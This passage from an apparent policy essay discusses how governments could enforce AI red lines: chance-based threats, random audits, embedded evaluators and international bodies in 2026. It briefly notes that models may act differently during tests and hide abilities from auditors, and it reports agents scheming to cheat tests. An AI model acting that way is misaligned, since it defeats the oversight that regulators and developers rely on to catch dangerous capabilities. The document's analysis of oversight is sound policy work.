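A regulator could also leave the response partly to chance. If each step carries a 5% risk of a severe response, twenty steps carry a risk of about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Taking smaller steps no longer helps the opponent, because a hundred steps carry a risk of more than 99%. But a single large step carries only a 5% risk, so the regulator would still need to guarantee a response to large steps.

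The response also has to be severe. Suppose the whole advance is worth 100 to the developer, and each step carries a 5% risk of a response. If the advance takes twenty steps, each step is worth 5, so the risk outweighs the gain only if the response would do the developer more than 100 of harm. If it takes a hundred steps, each is worth 1, and a response that does more than 20 of harm is enough.

Schelling called this kind of danger "the threat that leaves something to chance". In a nuclear crisis, an adversary may not believe a government that threatens to start a war on purpose, but the government can take steps that might start one by accident. The adversary has to take that risk seriously because war could happen without anyone deciding on it. A regulator that draws lots doesn't have this advantage. When the draw calls for a ban, the regulator still has to decide to ban a valuable product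 over a small step, and it has the same reasons to hesitate.

Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, showed how a small risk can work better than an all-or-nothing threat. In their model, a stronger country demands payments from a weaker one by threatening war, and neither can commit to keeping a promise. If war would harm both, an all-or-nothing threat gets the stronger country nothing, because carrying it out would leave that country worse off.

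Schwarz and Sonin then let the stronger country take a visible action that has a small chance of starting a war, like firing a shot over someone's head. If no war follows, the weaker country has seen that the threat is serious, and the stronger one can repeat it. There may then be an equilibrium in which the weaker country gives up everything it gains from avoiding war. This works only if the stronger country can repeat the threat indefinitely. If it could use the threat only a fixed number of times, the last use would gain nothing, so nobody would believe it, and the same reasoning would then apply to each earlier use.

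In the model, the potential aggressor makes the threat, but a regulator would be defending a limit. Schwarz and Sonin's example of a manager is closer to regulation. A manager who can only fire an employee gets just enough effort to make the employee worth keeping, but one who can also impose small penalties can get more effort. This supports Schelling's advice to divide a threat to match the steps. Companies can also divide their threats, for example by withdrawing one service at a time from a country with strict rules.

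Schwarz and Sonin also found that a stream of payments keeps the peace better than a single large one, because a country that has already been paid in full has no reason to keep its word. A government could apply this by renewing a developer's access to its market every year instead of granting it permanently.

The American government showed in mid-2026 that it could respond severely and unpredictably. Fortune (2026) reported that over two months the government restricted some leading models and selectively released others, with few rules and little transparency. Export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers. Companies therefore have reason to believe that the government might act. But the threat can keep them away from a limit only if they know which conduct makes action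 more likely, and the government had said little about that.

An openly random ban would probably not survive in an American court, because agencies have to give reasons for their actions. Random inspections are much easier to defend, and tax authorities already use them. They are also cheaper than bans, so a regulator could use them more often. If it audited one release in four and each audit caught a breach 80% of the time, a developer that broke the rules with every release would have a 20% chance of being caught each time and a 99% chance of being caught at least once in twenty releases. The auditors would still need a fixed baseline, because a small step may not break any rule by itself.

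### Who does the measuring

An audit is most useful if the developer does not control it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028.

Embedded evaluators could see a model before its release and watch how staff reach a decision, which METR could not do when Anthropic surveyed sixteen of its staff. But they depend on the company for access and may come to share its views. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November investigation, and embedded evaluators could face the same restriction. They would be more independent if someone other than the developer chose and paid them, and if the developer could remove only narrow categories of information, such as details that would help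 an attacker.

The law requires annual audits, but they may come too late. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow eightfold between audits. The developer may also rewrite its safety framework in that time. Anthropic revised its policy four times in less than five months in 2026, so auditors should check each decision against the wording in force when the company made it.

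Outside evaluators can't fully solve the problem of models that behave differently during tests. A model that hides an ability from its developer may hide it from an auditor too. In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws called recent reports of agents scheming to cheat tests and hacking companies a "warning shot". Records from the companies that supply computing power would provide a separate check on what a developer is running, though they would reveal little about what the model can do.

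Some people argue that transparency would work better than red lines, and almost all the researchers in the 2025 interview study favoured transparency. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop complained that developers had no standard way of reporting test results, which made models hard to compare. A reporting standard would take little effort to introduce and would give a responder the figures it needs to track gradual changes.

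Reports alone don't oblige anyone to act, but a law can combine transparency with a red line by stating in advance which reported figure triggers which response. Officials would still have the problem of choosing that figure, but several years of comparable reports would give them a better basis for choosing it.

### Bringing governments together

Even good measurements may have little effect if every government waits for another to respond. In the earlier model, a country that suffered a fifth of the harm from steps of 5 but bore the full cost of responding had to be 90% sure of another step before responding. If all five countries shared the cost equally, each would need to be only 50% sure.

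In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an international institution that could help countries act together. It could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders also called for compulsory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the initiative with Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

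If crossing a threshold automatically triggered a meeting, governments would find it harder to say they had not noticed. But the statement does not set the thresholds or specify what the states should do once they meet. It is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories (Hindustan Times, 2026). The IAEA could measure Iran's uranium and report it to governments, but it couldn't make them agree on a response.

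Governments that don't host leading developers still control access to their own markets. In November French President Emmanuel Macron brought leaders and companies together for the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. Developers promised to disclose known risks, help independent experts test their models, and set up ways to interrupt the models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in standard formats in a shared public repository. If they do, outsiders could use the repository to compare new models with a fixed baseline.

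Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Two weeks later Macron argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to gain access to markets. If enough governments agreed, they could enforce this condition without permission from Washington or Beijing. But their own citizens and businesses would lose access to any model they shut out, and a single large country that kept its market open could weaken the pressure on companies.

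In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could make it possible to slow frontier development when needed, and Anthropic had said something similar the week before, according to Gizmodo. Helping developers slow down together would address their argument that stopping alone achieves little. But a company can safely support a shared limit that it does not expect governments to create. A better test of its support will be whether it accepts a specific limit when its own model is about to cross it.

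### The deadline at the end of 2026

When the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* warned that the signatories faced "an uphill battle". In late November 2026, about a month before the campaign's deadline, governments were far from reaching the agreement it had called for.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres called for talks to begin on a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wanted the framework within a year and backed by independent oversight. He also called for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported. These measures would make it easier for governments to agree that a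 developer had crossed a limit, but he did not propose a particular limit or response.

Two days earlier, the talks on autonomous weapons had ended without the formal negotiations that seven countries had proposed. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, in the Los Angeles Times.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He said he would urge his successor, who had not yet been chosen, to make AI a priority, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. If governments finish the framework on his schedule, it will arrive almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline, and it might still contain no red lines. Time horizons that double every four months would grow more than sixfold during that delay.
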